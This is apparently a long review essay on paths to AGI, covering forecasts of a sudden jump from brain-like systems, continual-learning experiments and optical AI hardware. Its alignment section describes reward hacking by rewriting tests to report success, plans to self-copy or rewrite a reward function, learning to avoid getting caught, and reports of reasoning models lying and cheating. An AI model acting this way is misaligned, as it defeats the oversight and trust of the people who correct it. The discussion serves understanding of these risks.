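Byrnes expects that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models improve very rapidly, assumes millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes expects the step to take two years or less of calendar time, and wouldn't rule out it happening within a single training run.

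He explains the difference with a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly it resists improvement. In *AI 2027*, progress is fast because AI systems take over the research, which raises optimisation power. Byrnes instead expects low recalcitrance. He argues that without human text to imitate, a system must have nearly all the important parts before it can do anything that language models can't. After that, developers could add neurons, speed the system up, run many copies of it, or look up the brain's remaining tricks in about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. He therefore expects a sharp jump even if AI systems contribute nothing to the research.

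Greenblatt mainly objects that weaker versions would come first. Developers would probably combine an incomplete brain-like method with language models, or train it on a lot of human text, because this would give them useful results sooner. Progress would then be more continuous. Byrnes doubts that the mixture would work. He argues that a student with a module in her head that made her repeat whatever she heard would learn less, because she would stop asking what it meant. But this argument is about people, and developers have strong incentives to try every combination. They have already combined attention with recurrent layers, and training by imitation with training by rewards.

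Both sides appeal to Go. Byrnes notes that it took AlphaZero a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player, but very little more to become far better than any human. Greenblatt looked at the training curve of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40. From this and similar data, he estimates that each tenfold increase in computation adds 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill, so going from skilled to strongly superhuman would take 30 to 300 times more computation. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, that increase would take 18 to 30 months.

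This isn't very far from Byrnes's two years. But Greenblatt expects a slower rate outside Go, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when AI systems are matching the best humans. If that rate held across all 5.5 standard deviations, the factor would be about 38,000, or more than four and a half years of growth.

The amount of computation a method needs to reach skilled human level matters as much as how quickly it improves with more. A method that reached that level on ten chips could get 38,000 times more computation almost at once, because the large laboratories already own the chips. A method that first reached it on the world's largest cluster would have to wait for more. Byrnes's prediction of a fast jump therefore depends heavily on his claim that little computation is needed, which he defends less than any other claim in the essay. Greenblatt's 10% estimate for a sudden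 jump before AI automates AI research seems more reasonable than Byrnes's confidence, but 10% is still high for something that could leave so little time to react.

### Why it might be harder to align

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to learn by a form of reinforcement learning in which the system predicts the results of possible plans, a critic component estimates how good they are, and the system acts on the best plan. All of its competence would come from pursuing reward, whereas a language model becomes competent mostly by imitating what people do in similar situations, and so also learns ordinary human decency.

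He illustrates the difference with a man called Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. An observer without social instincts learns that queuing leads to ice cream, and will queue if he wants some. But he feels no urge to queue because others do, and doesn't care whether Ahmed gets served. A brain-like AGI would learn about people in the same way. It could predict their feelings very well and use the predictions to manipulate them.

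Developers would have to supply any concern for people through the reward function, the piece of code that scores what happens. *Foom & Doom 2* describes two ways in which this fails:

- The code may reward the wrong thing. A program that earned points for passing software tests could replace each test with a line that always reports success.
- The critic may judge a new plan wrongly. Normally the system tries the plan, gets its reward and corrects the critic, but a plan to copy itself elsewhere or rewrite its reward function leaves no chance for correction.

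Another problem with punishing bad behaviour is that the developer can punish only what they notice, so a system may learn to avoid getting caught as easily as it learns to stop misbehaving. Even if the system had good intentions one day, it might not have them later, because its weights would keep changing.

The two kinds of system may differ less than this suggests. Byrnes himself says that rewarding language models for succeeding by any means dilutes the decency they picked up from human text, and he cites reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. And if Greenblatt is right that developers would add human text to a brain-like system, that system might pick up some decency too. Whether imitation and the new method can work together is disputed, and the answer affects both how suddenly the new system would arrive and how dangerous it would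 be.

Byrnes is also less pessimistic than some. Evolution could shape human behaviour only indirectly, through drives such as hunger, but developers would write the equivalent of those drives themselves. He thinks the human versions of compassion and norm-following might amount to dozens or hundreds of lines of code. Nobody knows what those lines are, and much of his research is looking for them.

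The simplest objection came from a commenter, who argued that brain-like AGI is only one of many possible successors and that some would be safer than others. For example, a design that learned from human text more efficiently would keep much of what makes language models manageable. Byrnes's argument gives reasons to fear brain-like AGI in particular, so it shouldn't raise the estimated danger of every new paradigm by the same amount.

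### The people building alternatives

Several well-known researchers have left the mainstream to build something different. They disagree with one another about what current models lack.

LeCun thinks language models lack a model of the physical world. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes him as expecting the first AGIs to use deep learning but not language models. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed networks that predict an abstract summary of what happens next instead of every pixel or word. One part of the network turns the present scene into a vector, another predicts the vector of a later scene, and training reduces the difference between the predicted vector and the actual one. The system can then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. In 2025 his group at Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million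 hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could guide robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories to pick up objects and put them down, though this is still far from general intelligence. LeCun has since left Meta to found a company, AMI Labs.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks AI still lacks the ability to learn from experience. He founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. The founders' "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so a system's approximations need constant updating. They consider synthetic training data "a big mistake". They are aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much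 power as a human brain uses. Systems can lose old abilities during new training, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says it is "totally curable" with the ideas behind his continual backpropagation algorithm, but the published tests of that algorithm used networks with far fewer than a trillion parameters.

Tworek also wants systems that keep learning and a successor to the transformer. He left OpenAI in January 2026 and started a company, Core Automation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the main weakness of current models is poor generalisation. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and is good at little else. He expected a superintelligence to learn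 each job after release, as a new employee does. He declined to describe his method, and his company had not yet released a model.

By late 2026 the leading general-purpose models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so none of the four had overtaken the approach they criticise. Their reputations are some evidence that the weaknesses are real, though capsule networks also had a famous inventor and never became widely used. Sutton, Tworek and Sutskever all want models to keep learning after release, which large laboratories are pursuing too. Continual learning could therefore reach users as an addition to the transformer, even if their companies fail.

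Byrnes worries about researchers like these for another reason. He says nearly everyone he can think of who is working on a more powerful successor to language models presents the work as safer or more controllable, and he believes most of them are sincere but mistaken.

### If new methods arrive only when scaling stalls

Alexander reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Byrnes about the size of the jump. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* treats past paradigms as ways to keep scaling after an older method stopped improving with more computation. While language models still improve with scale, a laboratory has little reason to risk a large training run on an unproven method. If they stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try existing proposals. He expects one of these to work, and progress to continue from where it left off at about the same rate. On this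 view, extending the current trend gives the best forecast of AI progress, even for someone who is sure that language models will fail.

The incentives he describes are real, and the 2026 proofs suggest that scaling hasn't stalled. Both make a large shift at the leading laboratories less likely in the near future. But Moonshot AI didn't wait for a stall before replacing most of its full-attention layers to save computation. Laboratories evidently adopt new methods early when the savings are large and the risk is modest.

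Alexander's claim that the old rate will resume has less support. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's lead over older recurrent networks grew with computation, so its arrival may have changed the rate of progress as well as extending it. Alexander also assumes that the successor will come from proposals laboratories already have and will need their computers, whereas Byrnes imagines a small group whose method needs neither. A small system that learns a wide range of skills from very little data and keeps improving would be early evidence for Byrnes's view. A design that only matches the leading models, at a similar cost, would fit Alexander's view better.

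### Whether AI will find the next paradigm

Byrnes expected language models to help with the search for the new paradigm only in the way that programming tools and search engines do. He added that he wouldn't much care if the models found it by themselves, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

The comparison with programming tools is much less convincing now. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, thinks the methods behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including making better AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

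A new learning algorithm is only partly testable in this sense. Lean can confirm a proof with near certainty, but judging a learning algorithm requires training models with it, and a small test can mislead if the advantage appears only at scale. Testing would be much easier if Byrnes is right about how little computation the next paradigm needs. A thousand training runs, each at the estimated cost of a human lifetime's computation, would cost about $200 million at 2025 prices, which a leading laboratory could afford. Runs at his own lower estimate would cost far less. AI systems should find the next paradigm more easily by trial and error if it is cheaper to train.

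They would also need good ideas to try. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. These are serious weaknesses for a researcher seeking a new paradigm, who must decide which odd results deserve another month of work. However, Epoch's tasks did not involve inventing learning algorithms, and the 3-SAT result came from a model that the public could not use.

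The most plausible route for now resembles Alpöge's. A human expert picks a promising direction, and AI systems do far more of the search than any research group could. Reusing existing ideas is less limiting than it sounds, because attention and backpropagation both existed for years before they became dominant. AI systems could go back through neglected proposals and test each at several scales. This would raise the chance of a shift within the next few years and favour the laboratories with the best models and the most chips. Byrnes's small group in a basement would then be less likely to find the new method first, but if the method ran on ten chips, the laboratory that found it might not be able to keep it to itself for long.

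## Experiments with models that keep learning

Sutton, Tworek and Sutskever all want to build AI that keeps learning after release. This is usually called "continual learning," a name Sutton finds odd. He told Sequoia Capital that "all learning is continual" and that nobody needed the adjective until recently. Other researchers have published tests of several ways to build such AI, nearly all on models far smaller than the leading ones.

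### What has to change, and where

A deployed system is a continual learner if its own experience changes it persistently. It is an effective one if it also learns useful things efficiently and keeps its old abilities. The first condition is a matter of yes or no, while the other two are matters of degree. Five parts of an agent built on a language model can change:

- The weights.
- The context, meaning the text in front of the model while it works.
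- Memory banks, which hold notes or saved internal numbers for later use.
- The scaffold, the program around the model that decides what it sees and in what order it works.
- The tools, meaning other programs that the agent can run, including ones it wrote itself.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, reduces these to two. Let $\theta_n$ be the weights, $s_n$ everything stored outside them, and $e_n$ the latest experience. Learning is then an update

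$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

and a system with frozen weights can learn only through $s$.

### Forgetting, with two tasks and two weights

Changing the weights is risky because the same weights serve many purposes. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) describes how a network that learns task A and then task B can abruptly lose the ability to do A, because training on B changes weights that A depended on.

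A model with only two weights is enough to show this. Suppose its loss on task A is

$$L_A = 10(\theta_1 - 1)^2 + 0.1(\theta_2 - 1)^2$$

Training on A sets both weights to 1, but the first matters a hundred times as much to A's loss as the second. Task B only requires the weights to add up to 4, so $L_B = (\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 4)^2$. Gradient descent on B raises both weights equally, to 2 and 2. The loss on B is now zero, but the loss on A has risen from zero to 10.1. Weights of 1 and 3 would have solved B just as well, with a loss of only 0.4 on A, but B's loss does not favour them over 2 and 2.

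The 2016 paper's remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a term that does:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$$

Here $\theta^*_i$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of task A, $F_i$ measures how important that weight was for A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and it pulls harder on the important weights. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks* explains how to compute $F_i$. After training on A, the program goes through A's data once more, measures how sensitive the log-probability of each answer is to the weight, squares that sensitivity and takes the average.

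In the two-weight model, values of 20 and 0.2 for $F$ match the curvature of A's loss. With $\lambda = 1$, training on B then ends with the weights at about 1.02 and 2.80. The loss on A is 0.33 instead of 10.1, and the loss on B is 0.03 instead of zero.

Real networks show the same trade-off. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) published a replication under the same title as the original, using images of handwritten digits that were rotated or had their pixels shuffled. The method greatly reduced forgetting but made the network slightly worse at learning new tasks.

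The method works less well over a long series of tasks. Each new task adds penalties for changing weights, so fewer weights are free to change, and *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning* reports that performance on old tasks became harder to preserve as the number of tasks grew. The version for graph networks also stores the old value and the importance of every weight for every past task, so ten tasks need twenty extra numbers per weight. The penalty treats each weight separately, although weights work in combination, and it is accurate only near the old values. Someone also has to decide where one task ends and the next begins, which is hard with a stream of conversations.

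### Mixing in old examples

Replay is a simpler remedy. The developer mixes some old examples into the new training data, so that gradient descent keeps reinforcing the old abilities. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, tested replay by continuing to pretrain Llama models on additional languages, with 100 billion tokens for each. The models learned stably and without forgetting. Gradient alignment, which favours updates that help with both old and new data, had the same effect.

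Replaying a small amount of old data was a better use of computation than using a larger model, but replaying a lot was worse. This is partly because replay increases the amount of data the developer must process, by 11% if one in ten training examples is old and by 100% if half are.

Replay doesn't protect every ability equally. *Beyond Retention* (Meng, 2026) found that it improved performance on earlier text-classification tasks but badly damaged code generation. Meng's alternative identifies the directions in weight space that matter for earlier tasks and allows new updates only at right angles to them. Replay also requires the old training data, which the original developer has but a company adapting someone else's open-weight model usually doesn't.

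### Networks that can no longer learn

Even a network that never needed its old abilities could run into trouble, because long training can reduce its ability to learn. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, 2024) tested this on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling apart two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A network might learn to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. The tasks don't get harder, so falling scores mean the network is getting worse at learning. Networks trained with standard backpropagation reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

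A simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning did worse still. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode, although the task had not changed.

Most of the units in the ant's network had gone dormant. The team's solution, continual backpropagation, works like ordinary backpropagation but also gives a tiny fraction of the less-used units new random weights at each step. This kept the image networks learning over thousands of tasks. An old technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step also did well on ImageNet, which suggests that the problem is fairly easy to treat once it is noticed.

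Sutton's claim that the ideas behind this algorithm make forgetting "totally curable" goes well beyond these results, which concern loss of plasticity, a different problem. In a further test, where the number of categories grew from 5 to 100, the team deliberately kept training the network on the old categories, so it had little opportunity to forget them. Dohare and colleagues also thought a systematic study of large language models would be too expensive, since their own study needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training one network.

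### Learning while reading

Other experiments build the learning into the way a model processes text. In test-time training, the model goes on adjusting its weights while it reads a document. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, used a transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens or so. It works as follows:

1. The model reads about 1,000 tokens and predicts each one before it sees it.
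2. It averages the slopes of its prediction losses $\ell_t$ over those $b$ tokens and takes one step of gradient descent: $W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_t \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$.
3. It reads the next 1,000 tokens with the changed weights.

Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change. Each of them has a second layer beside it that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. The developers run the whole procedure during training to choose starting weights that give a low loss after the updates. Without this preparation, learning from what it read helped a small test model only slightly.

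With 3 billion weights and texts of 128,000 tokens, the system predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. But when the team hid a passkey in a text of that length, the system found it only 6% of the time, against 99% for full attention. The system's attention window covers about 6% of a text that long and a quarter of a 32,000-token text, where the success rate was 24%. So the model probably found the key only when the key was inside the window, and its weight updates probably stored the gist of the text but hardly any exact details. The model also starts each new text from the same initial weights, so the updates serve more as a faster short-term memory than as a way of learning on the job.

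*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google, aims to connect short-term and long-term memory. It describes the transformer as updating at two extreme speeds. Attention adapts to every token but keeps nothing afterwards, while the other weights never change after training. The paper's model, Hope, has a chain of layers that update at different intervals. The fast layers learn new material, and the slow ones keep it longer. In the full version, a memory network replaces attention and generates its own learning targets and learning rate as it processes text.

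Their most relevant test resembles the two-task example. A model was given material on two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, in its context and then translated from both into English. When an ordinary model was given the languages in sequence, it translated far worse than when it was given only one. Hope with three extra levels of memory was also given them in sequence, and it almost matched the ordinary model's scores on single languages. The researchers made this version by converting layers of an existing Llama model and training it on another 15 billion tokens, so a laboratory wouldn't have to train a new model from scratch. In tests of sorting short texts into a growing list of categories, converted models also outperformed elastic weight consolidation.

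The full version, without attention, is less convincing. With 1.3 billion weights, it averaged 58.0 on tests of language and common sense, against 53.4 for a comparable transformer. But on a test of finding one of several items hidden in 16,000 tokens, it scored 14.8 and the transformer scored 61.4. A version that kept attention and added only the multi-speed layers scored 60.8. Like the recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid and Kimi K3, the multi-speed layers seem most useful when combined with attention.

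### Lessons that the model writes for itself

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model studies a text as people often do, by taking notes and working out what follows. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a list of implications and trains on that list. It then answers questions without seeing the passage. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning rewards the lists that led to the best answers, so the model gets better at writing useful training material.

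The test model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before learning. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%. Training on implications the model wrote itself raised it to 39.7%, and adding the outer loop raised it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it achieved with material written by the much larger GPT-4.1. When the model learned 200 passages together, it scored 43.8% with the outer loop.

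SEAL also learned to choose its own training settings for visual puzzles. Its success rate was 72.5%, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. But the test used only eight puzzles with five attempts each, and the team had picked puzzles it knew the small model could solve with the right settings.

SEAL did worse on forgetting. As it learned new passages, its scores on earlier ones gradually fell. Each trial of a list took 30 to 45 seconds, because the system had to train and test a model to get a single reward. It also needed questions with known answers for every passage. The researchers had chosen passages that the model could already understand fully when they were in its context, so the training recovered only part of what pasting in the text would have achieved.

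### Notes, files and past attempts

The leading products mostly paste remembered text into the model's context. ChatGPT and Claude can summarise earlier conversations and load the summary at the start of a new one. Coding agents read files of project instructions, such as CLAUDE.md, and folders of written skills, and they can revise both. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies agents that rewrite such skills after feedback while the underlying model stays frozen.

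At the start of 2026, no leading model was known to change its weights through use. In October, *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) still described retraining after every session as prohibitively expensive, and warned that fine-tuning on a few recent interactions erodes a model's general abilities. Deployed systems can still pick up a user's preferences, a project's conventions and any procedure that can be put into words, but an agent that has fixed a thousand bugs is no better at fixing the next one unless it or someone else has written down a lesson.

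Even a written lesson can do harm if the agent applies it too widely. A user who asks for a shorter answer might want short answers to everything, or only to questions about recipes. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats this as a central problem for any model that learns from its users' replies, because one reply may support several changes under different conditions, or no change at all.

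The best direct comparison of keeping notes and updating weights appeared in November 2026. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested the 9-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 on 109 tasks in four settings: repairing a code library, handling files through apps, measuring things in a simulated laboratory, and correcting queries to a financial database. The agent did the tasks in each setting one after another, and each task was scored before the agent could learn from it. The agent could keep past attempts in its context, update its weights by reinforcement learning, or do both. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, using the memory rule that did best overall.

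| Setting | No learning | Weights only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code library | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Files | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Laboratory | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Financial database | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Context raised the average more than twice as much as weight updates did. Adding weight updates to the best memory rule gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, although they raised the average under all four memory rules that the team tried. In a second method of updating the weights, the model learns from a version of itself that has seen a successful attempt or the feedback. This method lowered the average when used alone.

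The best memory rule kept one successful attempt per task until the memory was full, then stored nothing more. It narrowly beat a rule that kept replacing old attempts with new ones. The agent therefore got most of its benefit from early experience and in that sense soon stopped learning.

Past attempts also led the agent to submit answers on the database tasks more and more often without running a single query to check them. Adding reinforcement learning brought the checks back. Weight updates may therefore be useful mainly for teaching an agent how to use its notes, which a larger notebook wouldn't do.

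### One model, many customers

Updating weights separately for each customer makes a model much less efficient to run. Suppose 64 customers each need a token at the same moment. If they share a model, the chip reads each weight from memory once and uses it for all 64, which is called batching. If each customer has a separate model, the chips have to read 64 sets of weights, and reading them is often the slowest part of the work. Separate models also need more storage. A full copy of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights takes 1.4 terabytes at four bits per weight, so copies for a thousand customers would take 1.4 petabytes.

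Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this cost. The large weight matrix $W$ stays fixed, and training changes only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product the model adds to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a square matrix with 7,168 rows, the length of Kimi K3's vectors, it has 51 million entries. With the thin dimension set to 32, as in Mirtaheri's experiments, $B$ and $A$ together have 459,000, or 0.9% as many. A server can apply the shared $W$ to all customers' requests together and then add each customer's small correction. SEAL also uses such adapters. Hope would be much harder to serve, because most of its weights can change in every session.

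Privacy and security are also reasons to use separate adapters. If one shared model learned from all its users, a company's secrets could surface in a competitor's conversation, and a malicious user could teach the model to harm others. Separate adapters limit both problems, but an agent that learns a useful trick at one company can't use it at the next. To share such lessons, the developer would have to collect them, remove private details and train them into the shared model, which is close to how developers already produce new versions.

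Losing certification may be a bigger drawback of continued learning than the cost of computation. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls this loss the "binding cost", because a released model accumulates benchmark reports, security reviews and integration tests that all refer to one exact set of weights. A business might accept the loss to get an agent that knows its code as well as an engineer who costs $200,000 a year. The benefit per user is much smaller for consumer chatbots. A developer could more easily make one update for everyone, such as one adding the latest news, and spread the cost over all the chatbot's users.

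### Is there a continual learning overhang?

Some people interested in AI safety suspect that there is a "continual learning overhang", meaning that the methods needed for continual learning already exist in published research and a large laboratory could quickly combine and scale them up. If so, models that keep learning could arrive with little warning, and people who expect AGI to take a long time because models can't learn on the job should shorten their forecasts.

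Researchers have at least partial remedies for forgetting, loss of plasticity and the cost of separate weights. Several work on existing transformers, so the need to scale them up is unlikely to cause a long delay by itself, as Moonshot AI showed with the design behind Kimi K3.

But nobody has published a system that combines the pieces, and some have had very little testing on language models. The tests were also short. The longest series in Mirtaheri's main comparison had 44 tasks, and Hope learned two languages, whereas an employee learns for years.

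A more serious gap is that most of these systems need help that a deployed agent seldom gets. SEAL had questions with known answers. Mirtaheri's agent made 16 attempts at a time, and an automatic grader scored every one. An agent doing office work usually does a task once and may never get feedback on the result. It would have to select which of the day's events to learn from, and none of these experiments shows a reliable way to do that. Training data may not help much either, because books and web pages rarely show somebody failing, getting feedback and improving.

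The overhang claim is therefore strongest for programming. Software tests can grade the work, an agent can attempt the same problem many times, and customers will pay for good results. Building a coding agent that practised overnight on one company's code and updated a private adapter would require no new discovery. The claim is much weaker for work without a grader, because learning from such work still seems to require an important discovery.

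Such a coding agent might not seem like a big advance at first, because weight updates added little to a well-filled context. But weights can keep absorbing experience after the context is full. Of the four settings in Mirtaheri's main comparison, the financial database had twice as many tasks as any other, and it was the only one where weight updates alone did as well as context alone. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one setting whose tasks also differed in kind. If the pattern holds over months of work, though, learning in the weights could be worth much more than tests of this length can detect.

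## Measurements of optical and other unconventional hardware

Serving every customer with a separate set of weights is expensive because a digital chip has to fetch each weight from memory before using it. Builders of unconventional hardware hope to avoid these fetches, or to do the arithmetic with far less energy, by using a physical process to calculate. The boldest claims have been about optical processors, which multiply matrices with light. But where researchers have published the power use of a complete optical system, it has been less efficient than an ordinary graphics chip.

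### How light multiplies a matrix

The basic component is an interferometer. It splits a beam of light between two paths, slightly delays one half and then recombines them. The halves reinforce each other where they arrive in step and cancel where they don't, so the delay determines how much light leaves through each of two exits. If the delay is an angle $\theta$, one exit receives $\sin^2(\theta/2)$ of the power and the other receives $\cos^2(\theta/2)$. A tiny heater sets the delay by warming the silicon.

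At 60 degrees, the interferometer sends 25% of the power to one exit and 75% to the other. The height of the light wave represents the number being processed, and power is proportional to the square of that height, so the interferometer multiplies the input by 0.5 at the first exit and by about 0.87 at the second.

An interferometer with two inputs can rotate a pair of numbers, and a mesh of them can rotate a longer list. Rotations never change the total power, so they can't produce every matrix. Shen, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Coherent Nanophotonic Circuits*, got round this with a standard result called singular value decomposition. Any matrix $W$ of real numbers can be written as

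$$W = U S V^*$$

where $V^*$ and $U$ are rotations (or reflections) and $S$ only stretches or shrinks each entry. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. A converter turns each digital input into a voltage, which sets the strength of a beam.
2. A first mesh of interferometers applies $V^*$.
3. A row of attenuators applies $S$ by dimming each beam. Entries of $S$ above 1 need optical amplifiers, as *Data-driven Modeling of Mach-Zehnder Interferometer-based Optical Matrix Multipliers* (2022) explains.
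4. A second mesh applies $U$.
5. Detectors turn the light into electric currents, and another set of converters turns the currents back into digital numbers.

Take a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and the input (1, 0.5). The first mesh outputs the sum and the difference of the inputs, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, which gives 1.06 and 0.35. $S$ has the entries 1 and 0.2, so the second beam dims to 0.07. The second mesh takes the sum and difference again and outputs 0.8 and 0.7, the same answer as ordinary multiplication. (Detectors measure only power, so a real design needs a reference beam or a second detector to recover minus signs.)

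The multiplication takes only as long as light needs to cross the chip, but setting it up is slow. According to *Complexity-energy trade-off in programmable unitary interferometers* (2025), decomposing an $n \times n$ matrix exactly takes, in practice, on the order of $n^3$ digital operations, while multiplying the matrix by one vector digitally takes only $n^2$. A mesh is therefore worthwhile only if many inputs pass through the same weights. A transformer's frozen layers meet this condition, but its attention scores don't, because they are products of two matrices that the model computes afresh for each text.

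### Why the other steps stay electronic

Between matrix multiplications, a neural network needs a nonlinear step. Without one, multiplying by $W_1$ and then by $W_2$ is the same as multiplying once by $W_2W_1$, and a hundred layers could do no more than one. Light is bad at this step because beams normally pass through each other unchanged. Special materials respond unevenly to bright and dim light, but Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling up for end-to-end on-chip photonic neural network inference* that nonlinear steps made this way are hard to chain together, which limits the number of layers. Shen's team read out the light after each layer, calculated the nonlinear step electronically and sent in new light. A chip from 2024, described in MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency*, did the nonlinear steps on the chip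 as well. It finished in under half a nanosecond with over 92% accuracy, though it still turned a little of the light into current.

Storage is a bigger problem. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, point out that no practical optical memory exists, so a language model's weights and its record of the conversation have to stay in electronic memory. Even a perfect optical multiplier would have to wait for that data to arrive.

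Precision is limited by the fact that light comes in photons, which arrive at random. If a detector receives $N$ photons on average, the count fluctuates by about $\sqrt{N}$, so the ratio of signal to noise is also $\sqrt{N}$, as *Quantum-limited stochastic optical neural networks operating at a few quanta per activation* (2023) states. One more bit of precision means half the error, and half the error takes four times as many photons. For $b$ bits the requirement is roughly

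$$N \approx 4^b$$

or about 65,000 photons for 8 bits and 4.3 billion for 16.

At the wavelengths used in telecommunications, 65,000 photons carry about 8 femtojoules (a femtojoule is $10^{-15}$ joules). One detector reading adds up a whole row of products, so an array 128 wide uses about 0.07 femtojoules of light per multiplication. *Photonic Neural Networks and Optics-informed Deep Learning Fundamentals* (2023) gives a reference value of 46 femtojoules for an 8-bit digital circuit. At 16 bits, the light alone would require over 4,000 femtojoules per multiplication, which would eliminate the optical advantage.

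An experiment confirms that very little light is enough for rough answers. In *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021), an average of 0.001 photons per multiplication gave an error of about 6%. The error fell to 0.2% at two photons per multiplication. More light did not reduce it further, because other faults in the equipment then caused more error than photon noise.

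These figures leave out the converters. *Green Light* (2026), a simulation of optical chips for transformers, lists a converter that takes a billion readings a second and uses 2.55 milliwatts, or 2,550 femtojoules per reading. Spread over 128 multiplications, that is about 20 femtojoules each. Including it cuts the energy advantage at 8 bits from about 700 times to about two, without counting the input converters, the amplifiers or the laser.

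### What the prototypes have achieved

Shen's team used an optical chip with 56 interferometers to tell four spoken vowels apart. The chip classified 138 of 180 samples correctly (76.7%), while a simulation of the same network classified 165 correctly (91.7%). The team estimated that optical networks could be at least a hundred times faster than electronic ones, and perhaps tens of millions of times more efficient at ordinary problem sizes. Ten years later, no prototype has come near that efficiency gain.

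In April 2025, *Nature* published descriptions of two much larger processors. The American company Lightmatter built one of them, with four cores that each multiply by a 128 × 128 matrix. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, it performs 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power, or 0.82 trillion operations per joule. It ran an image classifier, a program that plays Atari games, and the early transformer BERT, all without retraining. The company says its accuracy approaches that of 32-bit digital systems. heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently* also reports accuracy comparable to that of electronic processors, and says the processor wrote Shakespeare-like text and classified film reviews.

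However, this processor is only partly optical. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) describes it as distributing the inputs optically, then weighting and adding them electronically.

*An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) describes the other processor, PACE, from the company Lightelligence. Its 64 × 64 array accepts only zeros and ones as inputs, and it feeds the results back in until they stop changing. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports that PACE can solve a type of optimisation problem called an Ising model in five nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best systems with graphics chips. Language models, however, need much more precise inputs than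 zeros and ones.

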